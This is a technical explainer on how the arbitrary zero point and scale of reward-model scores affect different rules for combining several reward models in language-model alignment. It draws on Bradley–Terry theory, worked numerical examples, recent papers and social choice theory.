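# How the choice of reference value affects the combining of reward-model scores in language-model alignment

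## Why a reward score has no natural zero

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants use these scores to steer a language model towards answers that people prefer. Many use several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and combine the scores for each response into one using an aggregation rule, which is a formula such as a weighted sum, a minimum or a product. Some of these rules give different results depending on which score counts as zero. The usual way of training a reward model doesn't determine which score that is, so a developer who needs a zero has to choose a score, called the reference value, to serve as one.

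### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons, partly because relative judgments are often easier to collect than expertly written answers (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). A human labeler sees one prompt with two or more responses and marks which response is better. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The researchers then took a language model already fine-tuned on written demonstrations, removed its final layer, and trained the rest to return a single number.

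Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ it reads:

P(labeler prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(x, y) is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% probability that a labeler prefers the first response. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the labeler prefers the first response. Training makes the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible by maximizing the average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the labeler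 chose and y⁻ is the one the labeler rejected.

Now let C be any function that assigns a number to each prompt, and add C(x) to every score for the prompt x:

( r(x, y₁) + C(x) ) − ( r(x, y₂) + C(x) ) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The added constant C(x), called the offset, drops out, so the shifted model fits the data as well as the original. If one model scores two responses 3 and 1 and another scores them −7 and −9, both predict that 88% of labelers will prefer the first, and no further comparison of responses to that prompt could distinguish the models. Statisticians have long known about the offset, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, gives an extra constraint as the standard remedy. A score of 3 on its own could belong to the best response to its prompt or to the worst. Engineers who want to read a score as a confidence level, for example to decide whether to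 block an answer, therefore need a separate calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains.

The offset can differ from prompt to prompt because comparisons are normally between responses to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a fixed set of items, which is that comparisons determine all the scores up to one shared constant if a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Public leaderboards that compare chatbots can meet this condition. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, against another response to the same prompt, so nothing links it to responses to other prompts. Sun and colleagues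 argue for letting labelers compare responses across prompts. That would fix the offsets relative to one another, though one constant for the whole reward model would remain undetermined.

In practice a single network scores all prompts, so the offsets depend on its architecture, its starting weights and the similarities it has learned between prompts. They may even reflect something meaningful. But the training objective does not favor correct offsets, and a second training run may produce different ones.

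The offset would be free even without the sigmoid. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model from three assumptions: every response has a definite value, each annotator judges that value with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives the Thurstone model, which has a slightly different curve. The probability still depends only on the difference between the two values, so the offset stays free.

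Any zero has to come from outside the comparisons. The InstructGPT researchers added one constant to all scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. This sets one zero for the whole model but doesn't change any differences between prompts.

### Reward models that do have a zero

Whether a reward score has a natural zero depends on the kind of training data. Labelers can also judge responses one at a time, marking each as good or bad, toxic or not toxic, accurate or inaccurate. Researchers call a reward model trained on such labels pointwise. With the usual training objective for yes-or-no labels, its score estimates the log odds that the response is good, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. A score of 0 then means a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 means about 95%. Adding 1 to every score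 would turn predictions of 50% into predictions of 73% and worsen the fit, so the data determine the zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore combine pointwise models without any adjustment.

The zero from pointwise labels still depends on what the labelers meant by "good", so a strict team and a lenient team would place it at different responses. Unlike comparisons, though, pointwise labels include a threshold that people chose.

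Sun and colleagues also describe an intermediate method. It takes ordinary comparison data, splits up the pairs, labels each response a winner or a loser, and trains a classifier on the individual responses. They interpret the resulting score as the log odds of winning a randomized comparison. A score of zero means that a response wins half the time, so what zero represents depends on which opponents were in the data. Wang and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model and add a threshold, counting a response as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response.

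### What developers do with a score

Developers put scores to use mainly in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Without some restraint this ends badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the ideal solution would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response and produce nothing else. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the trained model's output distribution π moves away from that of the starting model, π₀. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) With γ for the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

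average score − γ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and the distribution that achieves the maximum has a simple form:

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / γ ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by the exponential of score over γ, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces the proof that the resulting distribution, q, is optimal. For any distribution π, the quantity to maximize equals γ log Z(x) − γ · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals q. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence.

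Suppose the starting model gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10%, and B scores two points higher. With γ = 1, B's share rises to about 45%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change that share, because the factor exp(100/γ) multiplies every response's weight equally and Z(x) absorbs it. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that reward functions that differ by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. Doubling both scores, however, has the same effect as halving γ and raises B's share to about 86%.

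The proof concerns the exact optimum, which actual training approaches through noisy estimates. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects shifted the scores to average zero for each prompt to reduce variance. So the choice of zero can affect how smoothly training runs even where it doesn't change the optimum.

In best-of-k sampling, the developer leaves the language model unchanged, draws k responses to the prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if no two responses tie, the probability of keeping a response y is F(y)^k − F⁻(y)^k, where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Both depend on the scores only through their order, so adding an offset, doubling the scores or making any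 other change that preserves their order has no effect. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence of the outputs from the starting model is at most log k − (k − 1)/k, or about 1.84 for k = 16. Earlier work had treated that expression as the exact value.

The two uses are closely related. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a softened version of best-of-k with an adjustable temperature. As the temperature falls to zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-k. At a fixed temperature, its output approaches the KL-penalized optimum as k grows, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

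A single reward model can thus do both jobs even though its offset is undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the application. With several reward models, the application includes the aggregation rule, and only some rules meet this condition.

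### Zero, scale and weight

Discussions of how to combine scores often confuse three separate choices: the zero, the scale and the weight. The zero is the point from which scores are measured, and changing it shifts all of a model's scores by a constant. The scale is the size of one unit, and changing it multiplies those scores by a positive number. The weight is how much the developer wants an objective to count. For example, converting Celsius to Kelvin moves the zero and keeps the unit size, while converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes both. Neither conversion affects how much temperature should count in a decision, such as where to go on holiday.

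The Bradley–Terry model gives scores a fixed unit, since each additional point multiplies the odds that a response is preferred by about 2.7. But that unit measures agreement among labelers. If nearly everyone finds one response slightly safer than another, their safety scores will be far apart even though the difference in harm is trivial. Two answers can also have similar helpfulness scores because people are split over which is more useful, even when the choice matters a great deal. The weight therefore reflects a separate decision about how much a point of safety should count relative to a point of helpfulness.

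Scale and weight are easy to confuse because a weighted sum depends only on their product. Halving a model's scores and doubling its weight leaves the sum unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on adapting models to individual users, meets a similar problem when it infers people's weights from their choices. Its formula divides the weights by a temperature, which measures how inconsistently a person chooses, so multiplying both by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The paper separates them by requiring the weights to add up to one. Changing the weight cannot offset a shift in the zero in this way. Standardizing scores can hide this difference because it changes the zero and the scale in one step, subtracting the mean to reset the zero and dividing by the standard deviation to reset the scale.

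### Where several scores come from

Developers may have several objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy. These can conflict, most clearly when a user asks for something dangerous. In the InstructGPT project, labelers prioritized helpfulness when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because the researchers had left the harder design decisions to later work.

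Developers may also train several models of one objective to guard against the errors of any single model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, identical except for their random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining seeds were used to pick the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time in both tasks the researchers tested this way, summarization and helpful dialogue.

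Different scores may also represent different groups of people. Korbak and colleagues note that labelers frequently disagree, which makes the idea of one true reward problematic. The InstructGPT researchers divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The gap is small, but the labelers all came from one hired pool, and groups with different values could differ much more in their choices. A developer could train one reward model for each group, which would again give several scores for every response.

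A small example with two objectives shows the difficulty. Take two responses to the same prompt, P and Q, and two reward models trained on comparisons:

| | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Response P | 4 | 1 |
| Response Q | 2 | 2.5 |

The helpfulness model predicts that 88% of labelers would find P more helpful than Q, and the safety model predicts that 82% would find Q safer than P. The training data support only these two comparisons. P's safety score of 1 could belong to a harmless answer that is slightly less cautious than Q, or to one that no company would want to release. Q's helpfulness score of 2 could belong to an excellent answer or a useless one. Training still needs a single number for each response, and the two comparisons don't determine which response should get the higher number.

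## Which aggregation rules change when a zero point moves

Comparisons between responses don't determine a reward model's zero point, so a developer who replaces a safety model with one that scores every response 3 points higher would want the combined score to favor the same responses as before. Some aggregation rules guarantee this and others don't. One can test a rule by adding a constant to all of one model's scores and checking whether the preferred response changes. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant instead tests whether the choice depends on their scale.

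The table applies both tests to responses P and Q from the example above, whose helpfulness and safety scores are (4, 1) and (2, 2.5). Each cell gives the preferred response, followed by the combined scores of P and Q. The sum uses equal weights. The median of two scores equals their average, so the median row adds an accuracy model that scores P at 2 and Q at 2.5.

| Rule | Original scores | Safety + 3 | Safety × 3 | Can one model's offset change the choice? | Can one model's scale change it? |
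|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | P (5, 4.5) | P (8, 7.5) | Q (7, 9.5) | No | Yes |
| Minimum | Q (1, 2) | P (4, 2) | P (3, 2) | Yes | Yes |
| Median of three | Q (2, 2.5) | P (4, 2.5) | P (3, 2.5) | Yes | Yes |
| Product | Q (4, 5) | P (16, 11) | Q (12, 15) | Yes | No |
| Mean minus standard deviation | Q (1, 2) | P (4, 2) | P (3, 2) | Yes | Yes |
| Highest helpfulness with safety of at least 2 | Q (only Q qualifies) | P (both qualify) | P (both qualify) | Yes, for safety | Yes, for safety |

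One reversal is enough to establish a "yes". The "no" entries need a proof.

### Sums and products

Write h for the helpfulness score and s for the safety score, with weights w₁ and w₂. If someone adds c to every safety score, P's lead over Q in the weighted sum is

[ w₁h(P) + w₂(s(P) + c) ] − [ w₁h(Q) + w₂(s(Q) + c) ] = w₁( h(P) − h(Q) ) + w₂( s(P) − s(Q) )

Adding a constant to one reward model's scores changes both responses' weighted totals by the same amount, so the difference between the totals stays the same. This holds for any number of reward models, each with its own offset. Rescaling can change the ranking, because multiplying the safety scores by k multiplies the safety difference by k and leaves the helpfulness difference unchanged. Response P leads response Q by 2 points on helpfulness and trails by 1.5 on safety, so with equal weights they tie at k = 4/3, and Q ranks higher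 for any larger k.

A product reverses these results. Multiplying the safety scores by k multiplies both products by k, so the larger one stays larger. Adding c to the safety scores gives P a product of 4(1 + c) and Q a product of 2(2.5 + c), so P overtakes Q once c exceeds 0.5. When the scores are positive, the logarithm of a product is the sum of the scores' logarithms. Multiplying the safety scores by k adds log k to both sums, which cancels when P and Q are compared. Adding c changes the logarithms by unequal amounts, so it can change the ranking.

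Multiplying scores can also rank responses wrongly when the scores are negative, as reward-model scores often are. A response that scores −4 on both objectives gets a product of 16, well ahead of P and Q. If a developer subtracts 10 from every safety score, P's product becomes −36 and Q's becomes −15. Both then lose to a response with original scores of (0.5, 1), which gets −4.5 even though it is less helpful than either and no safer. Anyone who multiplies scores therefore needs a zero below the scores of every response worth considering. Bargaining theory, which has long used the product, sets the zero at what each party would get if the talks failed.

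### Minimum, median and threshold

P's lower score is its safety score of 1, while Q's is its helpfulness score of 2, so taking the minimum means comparing P's safety with Q's helpfulness. Neither model's training data bears on this comparison. A weighted sum avoids the problem because it needs only the difference between the two safety scores and the difference between the two helpfulness scores.

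As the safety offset grows, the minimum gradually stops depending on safety. P overtakes Q when the offset passes 1. Above 3, safety is no longer the lower score for either response, and the rule ranks them on helpfulness alone. Subtracting half a point or more from the safety scores makes safety the lower score for both, so helpfulness no longer affects the ranking. It is impossible to tell from the formula alone that an objective has dropped out.

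If both models' scores shift by the same constant, each response's minimum shifts by that constant too, and the same response is chosen. The choice under the minimum therefore depends only on the difference between the two zero points, whereas under the product it depends on the position of each. The median behaves similarly to the minimum. It also takes a single model's score, and that model can differ from one response to the next.

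Under the threshold rule, shifting or rescaling the helpfulness scores has no effect, because only their order matters among the responses that qualify. Shifting the safety scores, however, can move a response across the threshold. If the safety scores all rise by 3 points, raising the threshold from 2 to 5 restores the original choice of Q. If they triple, raising it to 6 does the same. The threshold is therefore a reference value that has to change with the safety scores. If the offset differs from prompt to prompt, a fixed threshold of 2 is strict for some prompts and lax for others.

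For most of these rules, offsets matter only where the reward models disagree. If every model scores P above Q, no set of offsets can put Q ahead under the sum, the minimum, the median or the threshold rule. The same is true of the product as long as all scores stay positive.

### Penalties for disagreement

Developers who combine several models of one objective sometimes subtract a measure of spread from the average score, so that a response gets less credit when the models disagree about it. With two scores a and b, subtracting the standard deviation gives a familiar result:

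(a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2 = min(a, b)

This is why the table has identical entries for the two rules. (The formula divides by the number of models when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one less, as some software does, changes the numbers but none of the choices in the table.)

With more than two models, the mean minus the standard deviation no longer equals the minimum, and an offset can make a response win even though no model prefers it. Suppose five models score response A at 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and response B at 1 throughout. A gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and B gets 1, so B wins. Adding 10 to the first model's scores gives A 2.8 − 3.6 = −0.8 and B 3 − 4 = −1, so A wins. The offset has made the first model an outlier, and each further point in an outlier's score adds 0.2 to the mean but 0.4 to the standard deviation. A response can also lose this way without an offset if one model scores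 it far above the others, but then the penalty reflects a real disagreement.

Subtracting the variance instead of the standard deviation also makes the rule depend on scale. Doubling every model's scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the strength of the penalty relative to the mean depends on the unit, even when all the models share the same one.

### Why the offset cancels in training

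So far the question has been which of two responses gets the higher combined score. Training with a KL penalty also depends on how much higher it is. For a weighted sum, the offset cancels here as well. Give each reward model its own offset Cᵢ(x), which may vary with the prompt, and collect the weighted offsets into B(x) = Σ wᵢCᵢ(x). The optimum becomes

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( Σ wᵢrᵢ(x, y) / γ ) · exp( B(x) / γ ) / Z′(x)

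The factor exp(B(x)/γ) is the same for every response to the prompt, so the normalizing constant Z′(x) absorbs it, as with a single reward model. The distribution therefore stays the same.

Suppose the starting model produces only P and Q, equally often, and γ = 1. Training on the sum raises P's share to 62%, whether or not 3 points are added to the safety scores. Adding those points raises P's share after training from 27% to 88% under the minimum, and from 27% to 99% under the product. Tripling the original safety scores leaves Q ahead under the product but lowers P's share from 27% to 5%, so a change of scale preserves the product's ranking of the responses but changes the strength of the training signal.

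As Wang and colleagues point out, any non-linear transformation of a reward is sensitive to the unknown offset. This applies even to a single reward model. If a developer caps scores at 5, two responses that score 4 and 2 keep their 2-point gap. If the developer adds 3 to both scores before capping them, the responses tie at 5.

The offsets cancel even if training doesn't reach the exact optimum. For any language model, adding them changes the average weighted score by the average of B(x) over the training prompts. The developer chooses the prompts, so this amount is the same for every candidate model and doesn't affect which one scores higher.

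A common way to lose this protection by accident is to standardize each reward model's scores over many prompts at once before adding them. The standard deviation then includes the differences between the prompts' offsets, so larger differences increase the divisor and reduce the model's effective weight. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, estimated how much of the variation in six reward models' scores lies between prompts, and found shares from 34% to 64% on the public HelpSteer2 dataset. If two models' scores vary equally within each prompt but their between-prompt shares are 34% and 64%, standardizing over the pooled prompts would give the first model about 1.35 times the weight of the second. In the running example, a relative factor of 4/3 in favor of safety produces a tie between P and Q, so that difference in weight alone could reverse the choice.

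### Comparing scores across prompts

The proof for weighted sums relies on comparing responses to the same prompt. When responses to different prompts are ranked together or held to the same cutoff, offsets can change which ones are selected. Suppose a developer filters a large dataset for further training by discarding every response that scores below 2. Adding 3 points to the scores for one prompt could keep all of its responses in the dataset, including poor ones, without changing their order. Keeping the top 30% of the dataset has the same problem, and responses to a prompt with a high offset also displace responses to other prompts.

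If a team scores two versions of its chatbot with the same reward model on the same prompts, it can compare their average scores, because each prompt's offset enters both averages equally and cancels from the difference. The offsets don't cancel if the versions answered different prompts. Similarly, an average safety score of 1.9 on medical questions and 1.2 on coding questions doesn't show that the medical answers are safer. The team can't rely on the percentage of responses that score above zero, even with identical prompts, because the offset determines how many responses score close to zero.

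Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested selection across prompts using 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four rated responses. Six reward models scored all the responses, and for each model the researchers kept the 30% with the highest scores across all prompts. Depending on the model, the selected responses had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by human rating.

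They then centered the scores. For each prompt, they generated twelve reference responses with two small language models and subtracted the average reference score from the scores of the rated responses. This preserves the order within every prompt, but it changed between 23% and 50% of the selected responses and lowered the average rating of the selection for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. After centering, fewer selected responses came from the prompts with the best-rated responses and more came from the prompts with the worst-rated ones.

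Centering removed useful information along with the arbitrary offsets, because a prompt's average score partly reflects how good its responses are. In HelpSteer, about a quarter of the variation in human ratings was between prompts, and the models' average scores for the prompts had correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human ratings. Selections got worse even for the three of the six models that had learned from pairwise comparisons, so a network can apparently learn something about the level of quality from such comparisons, even though they don't require it.

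However, a developer can't count on this. In HelpSteer2, the human ratings barely varied between prompts, but the reward models' scores for the same prompts varied a great deal, so most of that variation can't reflect differences in rated helpfulness. Fixed cut-offs also transferred badly. A cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but on HelpSteer2 it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

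Training the level deliberately is more reliable. When a reward model learns from ratings, its squared error for a prompt splits into the error in the differences between responses and the squared gap between the average score and the average rating. Dropping the second part leaves the offset undetermined, as Bradley–Terry training does. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models with the correct average ratings, with averages shuffled between prompts, and without the second part of the error. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better than the version with correct averages (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%). But the responses it selected across prompts had ratings 0.118 points lower, a modest effect on a scale of 0 to 4, and the ratings were lower with all five random seeds. In a preliminary test, they also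 detected no difference between language models fine-tuned on data selected with raw scores and those fine-tuned on data selected with centered scores.

Comparing scores from different reward models raises the same difficulty, and the scale is also unknown. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, converts scores to ranks within each prompt before averaging because, as a footnote explains, the models' score ranges may differ widely and are not apparent. Ranks remove both the offset and the scale, but they also discard the size of the gaps. P and Q, for instance, tie on average rank, since each comes first once. Adding a third response with scores of (3, 0.5) puts P ahead, while adding one with scores of (1, 2) puts Q ahead, although the scores of P and Q have not changed.

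### Several models of the same objective

Differing zero points can cause problems even when all the reward models estimate the same thing. Eisenstein and colleagues, who combined five such models at a time, point out that the minimum and the median are "meaningless" if the models have different offsets for a prompt.

Suppose three models have offsets of 0, 10 and 20 for some prompt, and their scores otherwise differ by only a point or two. The minimum then always comes from the first model and the median from the second. Either rule still ranks responses sensibly, but it uses the score of a single model, selected by an accident of training, and loses the protection that the other two should have provided. The average ranks responses as it would without the offsets. An offset of this size is more serious when the models represent different objectives, because it removes an entire objective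 from the decision.

Differences in offset between models can also look like uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of a response's scores across several models, and uses it to set upper and lower bounds on each score. It then bounds the probability that a labeler prefers one response to another, using the largest and smallest gaps that the score bounds allow. Suppose one model scores a pair of responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 13 and 11. Both models predict an 88% chance that a labeler prefers the first response. But the standard deviation for each response is about 7, so if the score bounds are one standard deviation above and below the mean, the predicted probability ranges from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Taking the standard deviation of the gap would avoid this, because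 each model's offset cancels when one of its scores is subtracted from the other, leaving a gap of 2 for both models.

Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the offsets during training. To the usual loss for each pair of responses they added a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores:

loss = −log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ ) + η · ( r⁺ + r⁻ )²

r⁺ is the score of the response that the labeler chose, r⁻ is the score of the other, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The first term depends only on the gap between the scores. The second equals 4η times the square of their midpoint. Training can therefore shift both scores equally until the midpoint reaches zero, which removes the penalty without worsening the fit. A pair with a gap of 2 points ends up at +1 and −1. Penalizing the square of each score separately would also bring the midpoint to zero, but it would shrink the gap too and so weaken the model's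 predictions. In practice, one network scores many pairs, so individual midpoints land near zero rather than exactly on it, and the zero point for new prompts depends on how the network generalizes.

With the penalty, a score of zero marks the middle of the response pairs that labelers saw for similar prompts, so its meaning depends on the dataset. Eisenstein and colleagues used helpfulness pairs that came from a single language model with 52 billion parameters. If a stronger model had written the responses, zero would have marked a higher standard, and the same answer would have scored lower.

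This is good enough for models of one objective trained on the same pairs, because any shared zero will do. It is much less useful for models of different objectives. Safety data might consist largely of pairs in which both responses are harmful. Zero on the safety scale would then mark a harmful response, while zero on the helpfulness scale might mark a decent one, and taking the minimum of the scores would treat the two responses as equally good.

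The penalty can also change the result of a minimum or a product. If P and Q were the training pair for both objectives, centering would move P to (1, −0.75) and Q to (−1, 0.75). The sum would still favor P by half a point, but the minimum would switch from favoring Q to favoring P, and the products would tie at −0.75.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use a very similar penalty term in *ActiveUltraFeedback* for a different purpose. Their system decides which pairs of responses are worth labeling. It generates candidate responses with 30 language models, scores them with several small networks that share one frozen language model, and measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of those scores. They explain that without the penalty, the networks' scores could drift apart by arbitrary constants, and their standard deviation would no longer reflect real uncertainty. *RewardUQ*,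 by an overlapping group at ETH Zurich, calls the same term a crucial step that researchers often overlook.

In a system like this, the zero also depends on how the pairs are selected. Melikidze and colleagues found that some selection methods often pair two strong answers, while the methods they propose pair a strong answer with a much weaker one. The midpoint of two strong answers is also a strong answer, so a mediocre response would tend to score below zero when both answers are strong and closer to zero when one is much weaker, even if the prompts and candidate pool are the same.

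Neither paper isolates the effect of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues set η to 0.01 for both tasks that used comparison data and report no runs without the penalty. Melikidze and colleagues kept their coefficient at 0.01 in all experiments. The case for the penalty therefore rests on the algebra, which is sound, but we can't tell from it how far apart the offsets would have been without the penalty. Models that share an architecture and training data might have similar offsets anyway.

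Results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the offsets remaining between their reward models were fairly small. For summarization, they drew 64 responses per prompt and picked the best with five of their largest reward models, each pretrained separately. A still larger reward model then judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting model. The win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. If large offsets had remained, the minimum should have performed about as well as a single model, but it did better. Training the same five models with η = 0 would help to show whether the penalty made the offsets small. The mean should hardly change, since offsets don't affect its choices, so any larger drop for the minimum and the median would show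 how much the penalty contributes.

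## What social choice theory says about zero points and scales

Economists studied the problem of arbitrary zeros long before reward models existed. Social choice theory studies how to reach one decision for people who want different things, and one branch of it represents each person's welfare under each outcome by a number, called a utility. If we treat each reward model as a person and its scores as that person's utilities, an aggregation rule becomes a way of weighing one person's welfare against another's. This description is almost literal for reward models trained on different groups of labelers and an analogy for models of helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same mathematics applies in both cases.

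The approach assumes that utilities are comparable between people. In the textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin finds this assumption more convincing in some cases than in others. How far someone lives from a planned facility is an objective fact, but there is no common scale for two people's taste for a piece of cake. Scores learned from comparisons are more like taste in this respect. Two groups' reward models may both give a response 2 points, but nothing in their training ensures that the groups are equally satisfied with it.

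A developer could avoid the issue by pooling all the groups' comparisons and training a single reward model. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. It needs no zero because it uses only comparisons, but adding near-copies of a response to the candidates can change the result.

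Pooling also discards information about who prefers what. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population scores three alternatives A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half scores them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, so a pooled reward model can't identify B as the compromise. Separate reward models make it possible to find B, but only with a rule that compares the two groups' scores.

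### Three rules and the family that contains them

The utilitarian rule ranks alternatives by the sum of the utilities, the Nash rule by their product, and the egalitarian rule by the lowest one. In the example from Zhong and colleagues, the sum is 1 for every alternative. The product is ¼ for B and the minimum is ½, while both are 0 for the other alternatives, so the Nash and egalitarian rules choose B. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, object to the sum because it ranks giving one user 10 and another 0 above giving each 4.

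All three rules belong to the isoelastic family. For M people with positive utilities v₁, …, v_M, its members are

W_α(v) = ( (v₁^α + … + v_M^α) / M )^(1/α), with α ≤ 1

At α = 1 the power mean is the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As α approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and as α goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lower values of α give more weight to the worse off. If one person has a utility of 1 and another has 4, a small gain for the first counts as much as the same gain for the second at α = 1, four times as much at α = 0, and sixteen times as much at α = −1.

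Moulin derives the family from six conditions. The first three are that small changes in utility should not cause jumps in the ranking, that a gain for one person that harms nobody else should count as an improvement, and that it should not matter who has which utility. The fourth is that people who are equally well off under two outcomes should not affect how those outcomes are ranked. These four conditions imply that welfare is a sum of terms g(v), one for each person, with the same increasing function g for everyone. The fifth is that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number should not change the ranking, which restricts g to powers and the logarithm. The sixth is that transferring utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one should never reduce welfare, provided the gap between them ends up no larger than before. This rules out values of α above 1.

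The fifth condition, and therefore the isoelastic family, makes sense only if everyone's utility already has a zero point. Moulin restricts the condition to positive utilities and remarks that in most of his examples zero is the lowest feasible level. If we instead required that adding the same number to everyone's utility should change nothing, the sum would still qualify, but exponential functions such as −e^(−v) would replace the other powers and the logarithm.

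### Independence of zeros and independence of scales

Zhong and colleagues define two further axioms in an appendix. Under independence of individual zeros, adding a constant to one person's utilities never changes the chosen outcome, even if each person gets a different constant. Under independence of individual scales, multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant never changes the chosen outcome. They state that within the isoelastic family, only the utilitarian rule satisfies the first axiom and only the Nash rule satisfies the second.

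They give no proof, but a short argument shows why. A rule in the family implies an exchange rate between people, which is how much utility person 2 can lose in return for one more point for person 1 without lowering welfare. Differentiating the formula gives

exchange rate = (v₁ / v₂)^(α − 1)

Adding a constant to person 1's utilities changes the ratio v₁/v₂. This changes the exchange rate, and hence the choice between some pairs of outcomes, unless α = 1, which makes the exponent zero. Multiplying person 1's utilities by c turns each original point into c points and makes the ratio c times as large, so the exchange rate per original point is multiplied by c · c^(α − 1) = c^α. It stays the same for every c only if α = 0. The egalitarian rule has no such exchange rate, but it fails both axioms, as the reversals under the minimum showed.

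Fan and colleagues count independence of scales as a practical advantage of the Nash rule, since engineers don't have to tune the relative scales of different rewards. But their opening example concerns deliveries to customers, where zero obviously means no deliveries. The zero of a reward model trained on comparisons has no equivalent meaning.

The egalitarian rule needs only comparable levels, meaning that two groups that both score 2 must be equally well off. This is enough because applying the same increasing function to everyone's scores, such as cubing them, leaves the lowest score lowest and the choice the same. (Moulin's version also breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest utilities, so it never rejects an option that would make someone better off and no one worse off.) The sum needs comparable units but not comparable levels. The product needs neither, but each person's zero has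 to be meaningful.

Bradley–Terry training supplies only one of these inputs, a unit of agreement among labelers. A developer who is willing to treat that as a unit of welfare, perhaps after weighting, can use the utilitarian rule without further information. The Nash and egalitarian rules both require information that the comparisons don't contain.

### Measuring gains from a disagreement point

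John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) starts from utilities whose zero and scale are both arbitrary. If a function u represents someone's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a. Nash's solution uses the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. It considers the outcomes that are better than this for everyone, and chooses the one with the largest product of gains. For a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, with a disagreement point (d_h, d_s), that means maximizing

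(h − d_h) · (s − d_s)

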